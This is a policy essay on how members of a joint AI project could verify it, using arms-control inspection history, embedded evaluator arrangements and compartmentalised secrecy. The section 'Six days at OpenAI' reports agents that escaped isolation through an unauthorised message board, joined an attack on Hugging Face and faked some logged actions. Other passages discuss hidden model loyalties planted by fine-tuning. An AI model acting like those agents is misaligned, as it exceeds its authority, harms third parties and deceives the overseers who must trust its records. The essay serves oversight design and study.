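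The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles, is the most encouraging of the cases. Satellites could easily miss the missiles' mobile launchers, so the two sides needed inspections. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have learned about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes.

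In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States asked for access to only one production plant. It also devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there. American negotiators knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but decided they would detect enough. Soviet leaders changed their minds too, because they had concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide bureaucratic waste and incompetence. In the terms of the model, the sensor raised the ceiling because it revealed less to inspectors about everything else.

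Coe and Vaynman chose these cases to cover different periods, weapons and types of state, rather than at random. The cases show that the trade-off can sink an agreement and that careful design can sometimes save one, but they don't show how often either happens.

### Where AI data centres fall

The gap between the access inspectors need and the access a state can safely give depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes technologies using two variables, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on a technology's physical features, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. When distinguishability is low, inspectors need more access because they have to look more closely. Integration is how widely the armed forces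 and the economy use the technology. When integration is high, a state can safely give less access because inspectors are more likely to come across other secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe applied this to 24 military technologies and 29 episodes in the history of those technologies, and found a different pattern of agreements for each combination.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: states rely on spying or on restricted inspections |
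| **Hard to tell apart** | Production of nuclear material: states accept intrusive inspections because these reveal little else | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: a "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

"Dual Use Deception" describes a "dead zone" for arms control, where a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and both are widespread, so inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would also expose too many other secrets. The only agreement the paper found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal system of verification. The paper expects AI to end up there too, because it will meet both conditions. But its data exclude technologies that only support or improve other weapons, and it describes AI as largely that kind of technology, so this prediction is an extrapolation.

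A state can sometimes make its technology easier to inspect. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed to limit missiles in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe think a change in Soviet practice mattered more. The Soviet Union had begun to put its military missiles in underground silos while launching its space rockets from large, well-known sites above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart. Both changes may have helped, but if Vaynman and Volpe are right, an AI project can make itself easier to inspect by arranging its facilities differently.

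Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article about verifying AI agreements, notes that a large AI training cluster is a visible industrial site that needs power, cooling and thousands of advanced chips. Yet the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Outsiders can therefore identify the building but can't tell whether a computation running inside it is permitted. Anyone who inspects the computations to find out may also see every other user's secrets. An ordinary commercial data centre that also does government work is therefore in the dead zone or close to it.

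A joint project could do better if it had its own site and ran nothing else there. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make a similar point about efforts to build artificial superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks). They agree that controls on AI in general would probably fail, but they think a superintelligence project would stand out from most civilian AI work and that the economy would not depend on it until it succeeded. They suggest keeping its training clusters away from the computers that run military AI. They acknowledge that inspections would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips.

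A separate site would keep inspectors away from the members' unrelated military and commercial secrets, but not from the project's own training methods, which are in the records they have to check. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) explains why this matters. Negotiators can narrow what inspectors see when the secrets are incidental to the evidence, as they did with the INF sensor. But if the evidence of compliance is itself the secret, narrowing it removes the evidence. Vaynman's example is a declaration of where a state's military bases are, which is also a list of targets. Training records pose the same problem unless a machine can examine them and report only the result, which engineers have yet to show at the scale of a frontier project.

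The advantages of a separate site would also end once members began using the finished model in their ministries, companies and armed forces. Checking how they use the model might be much harder than checking how it was trained.

### What changes when the overseers are co-owners

When Coe and Vaynman's model is applied to a joint project, A is a member that wants to check the project, and B is the project's management or host state. "Arming" means breaking the rules, for instance by secretly training a stronger AI model. Each member might be in A's position at one time and B's at another. That alone does not undermine the theory, because Coe and Vaynman get similar results when both sides can arm and both can monitor. Three other differences between a joint project and an arms treaty matter more.

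The overseers own part of what they are inspecting. This helps in one way, because a host that breaks the rules could lose its partners' money, chips and engineers, so S may be large, and a large S lowers the floor. But a co-owner can demand more than a foreign inspector could, and it employs people who would understand what they saw. Harack and colleagues are optimistic about agreements to pool resources but more guarded about agreements to share knowledge, because the state that shares it has to trust the others not to misuse it. An inspection that shows a member how the project trains its models is in effect an agreement to share knowledge.

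A theft also can't be undone. In Coe and Vaynman's model, B can protect itself by ending inspections, after which A loses the military advantage they gave it. This is a reasonable simplification for some secrets, since Saddam could move to another palace and a navy can restock its depots. But if a member copies the weights, the project gains nothing by expelling its inspectors the next day. The copy loses value only as the project builds better models, and perhaps not even then if the thief can use it to keep up. The threat of exclusion from future benefits would also deter the thief much less.

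Finally, members can leave and take what they learned with them. Each inspection may reveal little, but a member that has inspected the project for five years knows far more than it did after one year. W_o^A therefore grows over time, which lowers the ceiling. Using the invented thresholds again, a project might begin with a floor of 0.6 and a ceiling of 0.8, and some years later the ceiling might be 0.4, even if nobody had changed the rules. The danger is greatest just before a breakthrough, when a member considering leaving would have the most to take. Methods also go out of date, which raises the ceiling again, and nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

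How much a project must reveal to convince overseers, and how much it can reveal safely, also differ from one claim to another. A project may well be able to prove its chip counts and model fingerprints safely, because they reveal little else, but perhaps not the absence of secret loyalties, which overseers can hardly rule out without the training data. It might therefore satisfy its members about how many chips it has and which model it has deployed, but leave them unsure whether that model has secret loyalties.

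Members might hand the inspections to a neutral body that reports only whether the project is complying. Coe and Vaynman accept that this would remove the trade-off in principle, but each state has to believe that the body will report violations honestly and that no rival has infiltrated it. UNSCOM was such a body, and it failed to keep the CIA out. A joint project would have trouble finding inspectors who understand frontier AI and have no ties to any member, since most people with that knowledge work for a handful of companies in a few countries.

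### Whether better monitoring would help

Daley argues that better monitoring technology could make agreement harder. His opening example is the negotiation over a complete ban on nuclear tests in early 1963. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides needed some on-site inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt, or how much spying, a government could tolerate, rather than the results of a technical calculation. The talks failed partly because of this gap, though the two sides had other disagreements too. The treaty they signed later that year didn't cover underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

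Daley thinks AI could turn this sort of disagreement into a feedback loop. A state that fears spying restricts the data it gives to inspectors, who then can't be sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other state cite this doubt to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which makes the first state more afraid of spying. Better analysis speeds up the loop because a system that can find a forbidden training run in a set of records can also find other things in them. Even summary reports of chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its computers are. The inspected state also has to worry about what future AI systems could extract from data its rivals have kept.

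In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis lets inspectors get the minimum assurance they need with less access, but it also lets the inspecting side learn more from that access. Whether the room for agreement grows or shrinks depends on which effect is larger, and Daley does not measure either. According to Vaynman, technology makes agreements easier if it lets states see more without anyone's permission, since they then need fewer inspections, or if it lets the inspected side confirm that inspectors collect only what the two sides agreed. It does harm if it makes cheating easier to hide.

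Daley's remedy is a design requirement he calls "filterability". An inspection system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He cites recent work that reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but says nobody yet knows whether such separation would work against a state. A joint project would need it to, because some of its inspectors would work for states.

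Negotiations haven't always followed Daley's loop. The INF negotiators broke out of it by asking for less access and accepting that they would miss some violations. Daley's main example is a treaty in which the United States and China would each declare their large training runs, and he assumes that both already want a deal. Members of a joint project would have shown that they wanted one by joining, but they would still have domestic opponents, and a politician who disliked the project could always suggest another way a partner might be cheating.

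Harack and colleagues are more hopeful. For most of the agreements they studied, they think states can probably find workable compromises between transparency and security. The exception is detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons, where they expect severe political difficulties. They are hopeful even though they assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work and that treaties may have to cover that work. Their optimism depends on verification equipment that states have yet to build and install.

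Katzke and Futerman argue that the compromise between secrecy and verification needn't be especially good. They describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does too. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back whenever it thinks the other has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing so, and even quite poor verification could provide that much confidence. This threshold depends entirely on the payoffs, which reflect their view that a race would be disastrous for everyone, including the winner. They add that states with so much to gain from an agreement would probably accept a relatively high risk of revealing some sensitive information.

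This works better for an agreement not to build superintelligence than for a project to build it. Two states that both hold back have no finished model for anyone to steal. A joint project would eventually have one, and a member that believed it could take the model and control it safely would no longer have the payoffs in Katzke and Futerman's example. Members might sensibly risk revealing a data centre's location or chip count, but they could hardly risk the weights, because losing them once might end the project's lead.

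Their argument undermines the demand for perfect proof, which Coe and Vaynman's model doesn't require either. Members could reduce the amount of inspection they need by making the project more valuable to those who stay in it, and increase the amount they can safely accept by choosing inspections that reveal less. Both take time. Harack and colleagues estimate that work on verifying rules for AI development would have to begin at least a year, and perhaps a few years, before full-scale checks could start. If the project waited until it had a model worth stealing, its members would have to negotiate inspections when they had the most to fear from them.

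## Cleared inspectors and resident auditors

The most familiar way to check a secret programme is to let a few trusted people in. They pass a security check, enter the secure area, examine whatever they need to judge a claim, and report only a conclusion, in a form both sides agreed beforehand. The government that sent them might learn that a joint AI project trained no undeclared model, but it never sees the training records and has to trust the inspectors who did. Arms-control bodies have worked like this for decades, and AI companies began to try it in 2026.

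### The terms of entry

The members first have to agree who vets the inspectors. If the host state does it alone, it can reject anyone who is good at finding problems. If each member vets its own people, the others have to trust the vetting of a government they partly suspect. A joint security office could vet the inspectors instead, with each member entitled to object to anyone the office proposes.

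That right needs limits, or a host could keep objecting until only friendly inspectors remained. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives each member state 30 days to refuse any inspector proposed by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out its inspections. A state may also remove an inspector later, but not from a team whose visit it already knows about. If refusals leave the OPCW short of inspectors, its director-general can refer the matter to the governing council. When one state accuses another of cheating, nobody from either country may serve on the inspection team. A joint project with five members could copy these rules and still draw inspectors from three countries in a dispute between two members, though it might struggle to find enough people from those three who understand frontier AI.

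The members also have to decide how much warning the project gets before an inspection. Long notice gives the project time to hide a violation, while a visit without notice may expose secrets unrelated to the inspection. Agreeing on a route through the building reduces the risk of exposure, but inspectors should be able to leave the route when they have a reason to.

The project will want inspectors to leave their phones outside, work on its computers and keep their notes on the premises. But if the project can read the notes, it learns what the inspectors suspect, so they need storage that it can't open without them. Somebody must also check each report for secrets before it leaves. If the project does this alone, it could delete an unwelcome finding and claim that it was secret. The members could allow the project to remove certain types of fact but never a conclusion, and let the inspectors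 say publicly that it has removed something.

Finally, inspectors can visit or be based on site. Resident auditors see ordinary working days, which the project can't stage for them, and they know the place well enough to notice changes. But they also learn far more than visitors do, so they could leak more, and spending years beside the staff could make them less skeptical.

### Unannounced visits to centrifuge halls

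Gas centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, which raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations typically need a few per cent of that isotope and bombs around 90 per cent, but the same kind of machine can produce both. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, therefore wanted to see the halls where thousands of linked centrifuges run. The owners wanted to keep inspectors out because an expert could learn about the machines' design by looking at them. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) recounts how such disagreements delayed a standard approach to inspections for more than a decade.

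The Hexapartite Safeguards Project settled the matter in the early 1980s. It brought the inspectorates together with states that held centrifuge technology, including the United States, Japan, Australia, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. The last three jointly ran the enrichment company Urenco, so they already knew how to share a secret technology among governments.

The compromise was called "limited frequency unannounced access". Inspectors do most of their work outside the halls, where they weigh and sample the uranium going in and coming out. They may also ask, without warning, to enter a hall. The figures usually given are a maximum of two hours between the request and entry, and four to twelve visits a year for a plant of moderate size. Inside, they follow an agreed route, look for changes to the pipework, and can take radiation readings or samples that reveal how enriched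 the uranium is, all without needing to see inside a centrifuge.

Two hours is enough time for the operator to cover sensitive equipment but hardly enough to rebuild the pipes. The rest of the deterrent comes from the operator not knowing when inspectors will visit. Suppose an operator needs a month to make bomb material, and inspectors choose their dates at random. With four visits a year, the chance that at least one falls in that month is about 29 per cent; with twelve, it is about 65 per cent. The measurements outside the halls further raise the chance of detection.

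In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took Urenco's designs to Pakistan. He was not an inspector, and the leak happened before this arrangement existed.

A joint AI project could use the same approach to count its chips, or to check that the deployed model's fingerprint matches the tested model's. It would need to change the timing, because an operator can stop a training run and delete the files within minutes. Surprise visits would catch little unless the project had already been filing cryptographic commitments to its logs, which would let inspectors spot a missing or altered record.

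The arrangement works less well for checking a model for secret loyalties. An inspector can take a reading from a pipe and learn almost nothing about the machine that enriched the uranium, but an auditor would need training data that are themselves secret.

### Managed access in chemical plants

Chemical inspectors have a problem closer to an AI auditor's, because they may have to search a working plant full of commercial secrets without knowing where the violation is. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention may ask for a "challenge" inspection of another member. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies calls this right a key element of the treaty's verification. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows only inspectors specially designated for the purpose to carry out these inspections.

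The treaty gives the accused state at least 12 hours' notice before the inspection team reaches the country. The state may then negotiate over the boundary of the site and over access, but must let the inspectors inside within 108 hours of their arrival. The inspectors monitor the exits while they wait, then have up to 84 hours to inspect. The governing council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours of receiving the request.

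Once the team is inside, the rules on managed access apply. The host may take papers out of offices, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to checking whether banned or controlled substances are present. It may ask inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of searching them all. In exceptional cases it may let only individual inspectors into a particular area. A host that restricts access in any of these ways must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion by other means.

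Routine inspections of declared plants work similarly. According to NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, inspectors receive a briefing of no more than three hours on the plant, its access restrictions and its confidentiality rules. They may then question staff and examine records within their mandate.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex has the same legal force as its main articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. OPCW staff may see only the sensitive information they need for their work, and they sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. After a challenge inspection, the inspected state can read the draft report and identify confidential details unrelated to chemical weapons that it wants kept within the inspectorate.

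The OPCW's penalties for leaks are weaker than its confidentiality rules. Its inspectors have diplomatic immunities, which the director-general may waive after a serious breach, and the OPCW isn't liable if one of its staff leaks. A chemical company can probably accept that risk, but a joint AI project whose training methods leaked might also lose its lead, with no prospect of compensation.

The OPCW has carried out thousands of routine inspections, but no state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection. The rules for challenge inspections are therefore untested, though they cover the case that most resembles a joint project in crisis, when one member openly accuses another.

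Some of the techniques would still suit AI. For instance, auditors could choose training files at random. If one file in 10,000 contained planted examples, a random sample of 10,000 files would include at least one such file about 63 per cent of the time, and a sample of 50,000 would do so more than 99 per cent of the time. The auditors would then have to recognise the planted examples, and Lamerton and Roger's AI monitor became less precise as planted examples became rarer. Logging off the computers protects a chemical company's secrets without hindering the inspection much, but it would defeat an AI audit because the evidence is on the computers.

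### What each extra insider costs

Every inspector is one more person who could leak. Suppose each insider has a 1 per cent chance of leaking in any year, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of n insiders leaks is then

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each insider independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 5 per cent with 5 insiders and 39 per cent with 50. The 1 per cent is invented, since nobody has a reliable figure for such a project, but the calculation shows why security officers care so much about how many people have access.

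The insiders' chances of leaking are probably not independent. All of them may have passed through the same flawed vetting, and a spy already inside can tell a foreign service which colleagues are in debt or unhappy. If each of 50 people has a 1 per cent chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak could be anywhere from 1 per cent, if either everyone leaks or nobody does, to 50 per cent, if no two ever leak in the same year. The result would be far worse if everyone leaked. Each person's 1 per cent chance is also unlikely to hold steady, because a rival would try hardest to recruit people when the model was most worth stealing.

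Each new insider adds less risk to a project that already has many. With 100 staff who know the secret, the same formula gives a 63 per cent chance of a leak each year, and ten equally reliable inspectors would raise it to 67 per cent. If those ten came from governments that wanted the secret, and each had a 10 per cent chance of leaking it, the total would be about 87 per cent. On these numbers, whom the members admit matters more than whether they admit ten people or five.

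### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate on its premises. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had shared an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

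OpenAI first gave the investigators two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in all. They received a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and "thought", and they spoke with nine researchers. OpenAI did not pay them but supplied the computing they used for the analysis.

The two sides had agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added, and OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered. The scope excluded its agents' use of unauthorised message boards, which began in May, and their continued compromising of OpenAI's own systems after the period ended. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and how the behaviour had arisen in training. The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and locked away, and they had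 to ask for data rather than retrieve it themselves. According to The Decoder, METR had wanted much more access for investigations of this kind, including the ability to run every model involved and to search the training data.

Even so, they tested whether the evidence was complete by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that their records covered a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Inspectors in a joint project could do the same with any two sets of records that ought to match. On their first two visits, Wijk and colleagues had only about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They obtained the larger set after pointing out the gap in an early draft.

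They also had more material than they could read, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. The agents produced over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the humans did not catch for some time. They ran on an OpenAI model, and members of a joint project might not accept an audit by the project's own AI. In about 7 per cent of the records themselves, an agent had faked some of its logged actions. The fakes were small experiments, but a resident auditor would have to guard against false entries by the project's models as well as by its managers.

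OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. According to a statement at the front of the report, OpenAI made no other cuts that mattered to the conclusions, except those noted in the text.

### Evaluators with a desk

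Governments mostly test models from outside. The UK's AI Security Institute has examined unreleased models since 2024, including a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it tested jointly with its American counterpart. A state body can do this without sending anyone into the secure area, but it sees a model late and learns little about how the company made it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates models and would gain from deeper access, but its point about timing is sound.

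In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators inside the company and give them access like an employee's. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Later that month both companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes the accord's call to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", and notes that nobody had settled who would pay these auditors, what they would see or who they would report to.

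Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that a METR team had started work under the new terms. The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it shows the evidence to evaluators and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. This is the cleared-inspector design in a commercial setting. In November METR published an assessment of how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the concern the assessment caused about how close companies are to AI that builds its own successors. Evidently, a company's evaluators can publish findings that make people uneasy about the company.

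OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the accord. The four firms' reports were still to come at the end of November, and Transluce's staff were not due to start until early December.

The table compares three of the arrangements. It draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

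| | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six weeks | Six people for four months | Six people, from October 2026 |
| What they see | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts, safety-case documents | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see |
| What they don't | Anything further that OpenAI declines to share | Anything OpenAI withholds on security, technical or commercial grounds | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture |
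| What they may publish | Nothing about models used only internally; OpenAI may ask for redactions | Nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Their findings, without a veto; Anthropic may require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly |

Transluce said that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approves the team's members and chooses which staff they may speak to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages, and that interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors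 may ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Interviews also depend on staff feeling free to talk. CNBC reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees over their handling of sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Before the first inspector arrives, a joint project would need a written rule on what employees may tell inspectors and protection for those who follow it.

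The teams are also small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Krell sells security services, but the six days at OpenAI support his point. By the earlier arithmetic, a bigger team would also be a bigger security risk, so the members might do better to give a small team a narrow list of claims to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims made by the developer.

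### Spying, capture and disbelief

An inspector may be a spy, as some of UNSCOM's were in Iraq. Vetting doesn't reliably prevent this. Klaus Fuchs passed vetting before he gave the Manhattan Project's secrets to the Soviet Union. A project can search inspectors' bags and keep their notes on site, but it can't stop them from leaving with what they remember unless it confines them to the site for as long as the secrets matter.

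The best way to limit leaks by inspectors is to withhold secrets they don't need. Anthropic withholds its model architecture from METR for this reason. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors. According to the same article, Anthropic says it will generally try to share architecture details, after internal approval, when a question requires them. Anthropic also keeps the METR team's work from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. The worry about competitors is reasonable, since METR had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

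These precautions would be weaker between states. METR has a reputation to lose and contracts that a court can enforce, but a government can order its inspector to report everything he learns and then protect him. A joint project could reduce the risk by employing its inspectors directly, on long contracts, and barring them from government work for some years afterwards. That would not stop a determined intelligence service with an agent already in place. The members should therefore assume that anything an inspector can remember may reach that inspector's government, and show inspectors only material whose disclosure they could tolerate.

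Auditors may also come to see things as the project does or depend on its goodwill. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. Money can have the same effect. Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two already run a joint business group. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work, whose main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, looks much like contract work.

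A joint project could avoid some of this more easily than a company. The members could pay the auditors from their own contributions and give them a legal right of entry, so that management could not cut their funding or refuse to invite them back. They could also rotate the auditors before friendships formed, but then more people would learn the secrets. Suppose each auditor has a 1 per cent chance of leaking per year. Five auditors who stay for five years make 25 person-years of exposure and a 22 per cent chance of a leak. If five new people replace them every year and the old ones remember what they saw, the total is 75 person-years and the chance is about 53 per cent. This assumes that former auditors leak as often as serving ones and that the secrets stay valuable for the whole period. Longer terms, with a second, separately appointed team to review the work, may be better.

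The remaining objection is that honest inspectors may be unable to say enough to be believed. A bare "compliant" looks the same whether the inspectors saw everything or were steered away from parts of the building. The evaluators respond by publishing the limits of their work even when they can't publish the evidence. Transluce will list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo may say when OpenAI declines to confirm something its staff told Apollo. METR (2026) went further when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. It read the unredacted version and judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria.

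How much readers learn from this depends on how much they trust METR. Each member government could also send someone it trusts to read the full report on the premises. Transluce's terms include a similar arrangement, under which its complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The other governments would probably trust that reader least, so the full report should contain test results and reasoning but leave out any training methods that the conclusion doesn't depend on. The public can't send a reader, so its best evidence would be a report signed by inspectors from governments that distrust one another, with a list of the rooms, records and people they asked for and did not get.

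## Compartmented access and the overseer who sees the whole

Readers can learn little from a list of the rooms that inspectors entered unless they know how the project had divided its secrets among those rooms. Secret programmes keep their information in compartments, each open only to named people who need it for their task. Security officers call this test need-to-know. A clearance level records how far a government trusts someone, whereas need-to-know depends on the job, so a general with the highest clearance may have no right to read a file that a junior engineer uses every day. In the American system for intelligence secrets, each newcomer to a compartment gets explicit permission, signs a secrecy agreement, is added to a list of readers, and signs again on leaving.

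Compartments limit what each leak contains. In the earlier example, 100 staff who all knew the secret gave a 63 per cent chance of a leak each year. If the project splits them into four compartments of 25, the chance that somebody leaks stays the same, but the chance of losing any given compartment is 22 per cent, and the chance of losing all four in the same year is about one in 400.

### Where to put the walls

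A joint AI project could divide its secrets by component, by role or by nation.

| Division | What one spy could take |
|---|---|
| By component: training data | How the project chooses and cleans its data |
| By component: training code | Methods that any developer with chips could use |
| By component: weights | The finished model |
| By component: evaluations | What the model can do, where it fails, and how far ahead the project is |
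| By role | An engineer's detailed knowledge of one task, or a system administrator's access to many systems |
| By nation | Everything the spy's own country works on, which may include several components |

If the project divides work by component, some components expose it to larger losses than others. A spy who copies the weights gets most of the benefit of the data and the code without seeing either, so the project would want the fewest people to have access to the weights. If it divides work by role, administrators still have wide access because they have to keep everyone's systems running.

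National compartments would appeal to members that fear theft by one another, but they are the worst for oversight because a single government can order everyone inside a compartment to keep quiet. A real project would probably combine the three divisions, for example by letting only a few engineers from two named countries handle the weights.

### Three clean reports and a forbidden model

Suppose a project has three members, and each sends an audit team. Over 100 days the project runs 25,000 chips, for a total of 60 million chip-hours. The first team reads the chip logs, which list 52 million of those hours as approved training and 8 million as safety testing, with an approved label on every job. The second team reads the training records, which show that the declared runs took 52 million chip-hours and obeyed the rules. The third team reads the test records and finds sound tests that took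 2 million chip-hours. Each team truthfully reports that it found no violation.

But the project used 6 million of the hours labelled as testing to train a model that the agreement forbids. That is equivalent to running 2,500 chips for the whole 100 days. The first team missed this because it didn't know how long the tests took, and the third team missed it because it didn't know how many hours the logs assigned to testing. Anyone who compared the two figures would have found the gap, and neither figure reveals much about how the project trains its models. The agreement could therefore require the teams to exchange totals even if they may not read one another's records.

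Governments might take too much comfort from the three reports, because the teams checked different records and none had enough information to recognise the violation. If the teams had independently checked the same records, and each caught nine violations in ten, together they would miss only one in a thousand.

Exchanging totals would not expose a secret loyalty. Suppose the host's engineers add one through fine-tuning, in a small compartment labelled "security hardening". The work takes a few hundred chip-hours, too few to leave a visible gap in the accounts. The second team samples the main training data and finds it clean. The third team queries the model, a method that mostly failed in Lamerton and Roger's experiment. Someone has to know that the small compartment exists and then read its data. Overseers therefore need a complete register of compartments, even if they can't open all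 of them.

### How the Manhattan Project divided its work

The Manhattan Project was a secret Allied programme run by the United States, with British and Canadian scientists taking part. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, people were allowed secret information only if they needed it for their jobs, and only as much as their jobs required. Staff worked in small teams that could not inspect or discuss other teams' work.

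Managers on the Manhattan Project split up factory blueprints so that no single person could learn much about the whole. They told suppliers not to make and assemble equipment in the same place. Workers at one uranium plant received a plausible but false account of what it did. In June 1943, the leaders of the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories, which needed to cooperate, agreed on what information they could exchange and named the people who could exchange it. The agreement excluded information about reactors, weapons and timetables. For the most sensitive matters, Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, or a chosen group leader had to visit Chicago in person.

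General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, thought compartments also sped up the work by keeping people to their own tasks. Many scientists disagreed. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that the project could have had bomb-grade uranium eighteen months earlier, but nobody had put two and two together because "the two two's were in a different compartment". Szilard was one of the policy's fiercest critics, and nobody can test his figure. James Franck, another physicist, conceded that the secrecy had been necessary but said it had wasted talent and time.

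British officials found that the Americans also used compartments as an excuse to withhold information from them. Settling what the British could see took months of negotiation. A member of a joint AI project could do the same to its partners, and they would have trouble telling whether a restriction was meant to protect security or to keep an advantage.

### What Congress and the Secretary of War knew

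The Manhattan Project at first drew its money from the Army's existing budget to avoid asking Congress. By early 1944 it expected to need at least $600 million for the next financial year. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and two colleagues briefed three House leaders that February and four senators in June. The seven agreed to get the money approved without revealing its purpose. Patterson (1945), a memo by the under secretary of war, records that officials had also mentioned the project "in a general way" in secret sessions of a House subcommittee.

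Members of Congress who asked questions usually met a polite refusal. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* recounts that Stimson persuaded Harry Truman, then a senator, to drop an inquiry into the project's spending. Officials also talked Albert Engel, a congressman from Michigan, out of visiting the Tennessee site in 1943, but in February 1945 he came back with rumours of waste and insisted on an inspection before he would approve more funds. In May, Groves and his district engineer showed Engel and four colleagues around for two days. They came home satisfied that the money was well spent.

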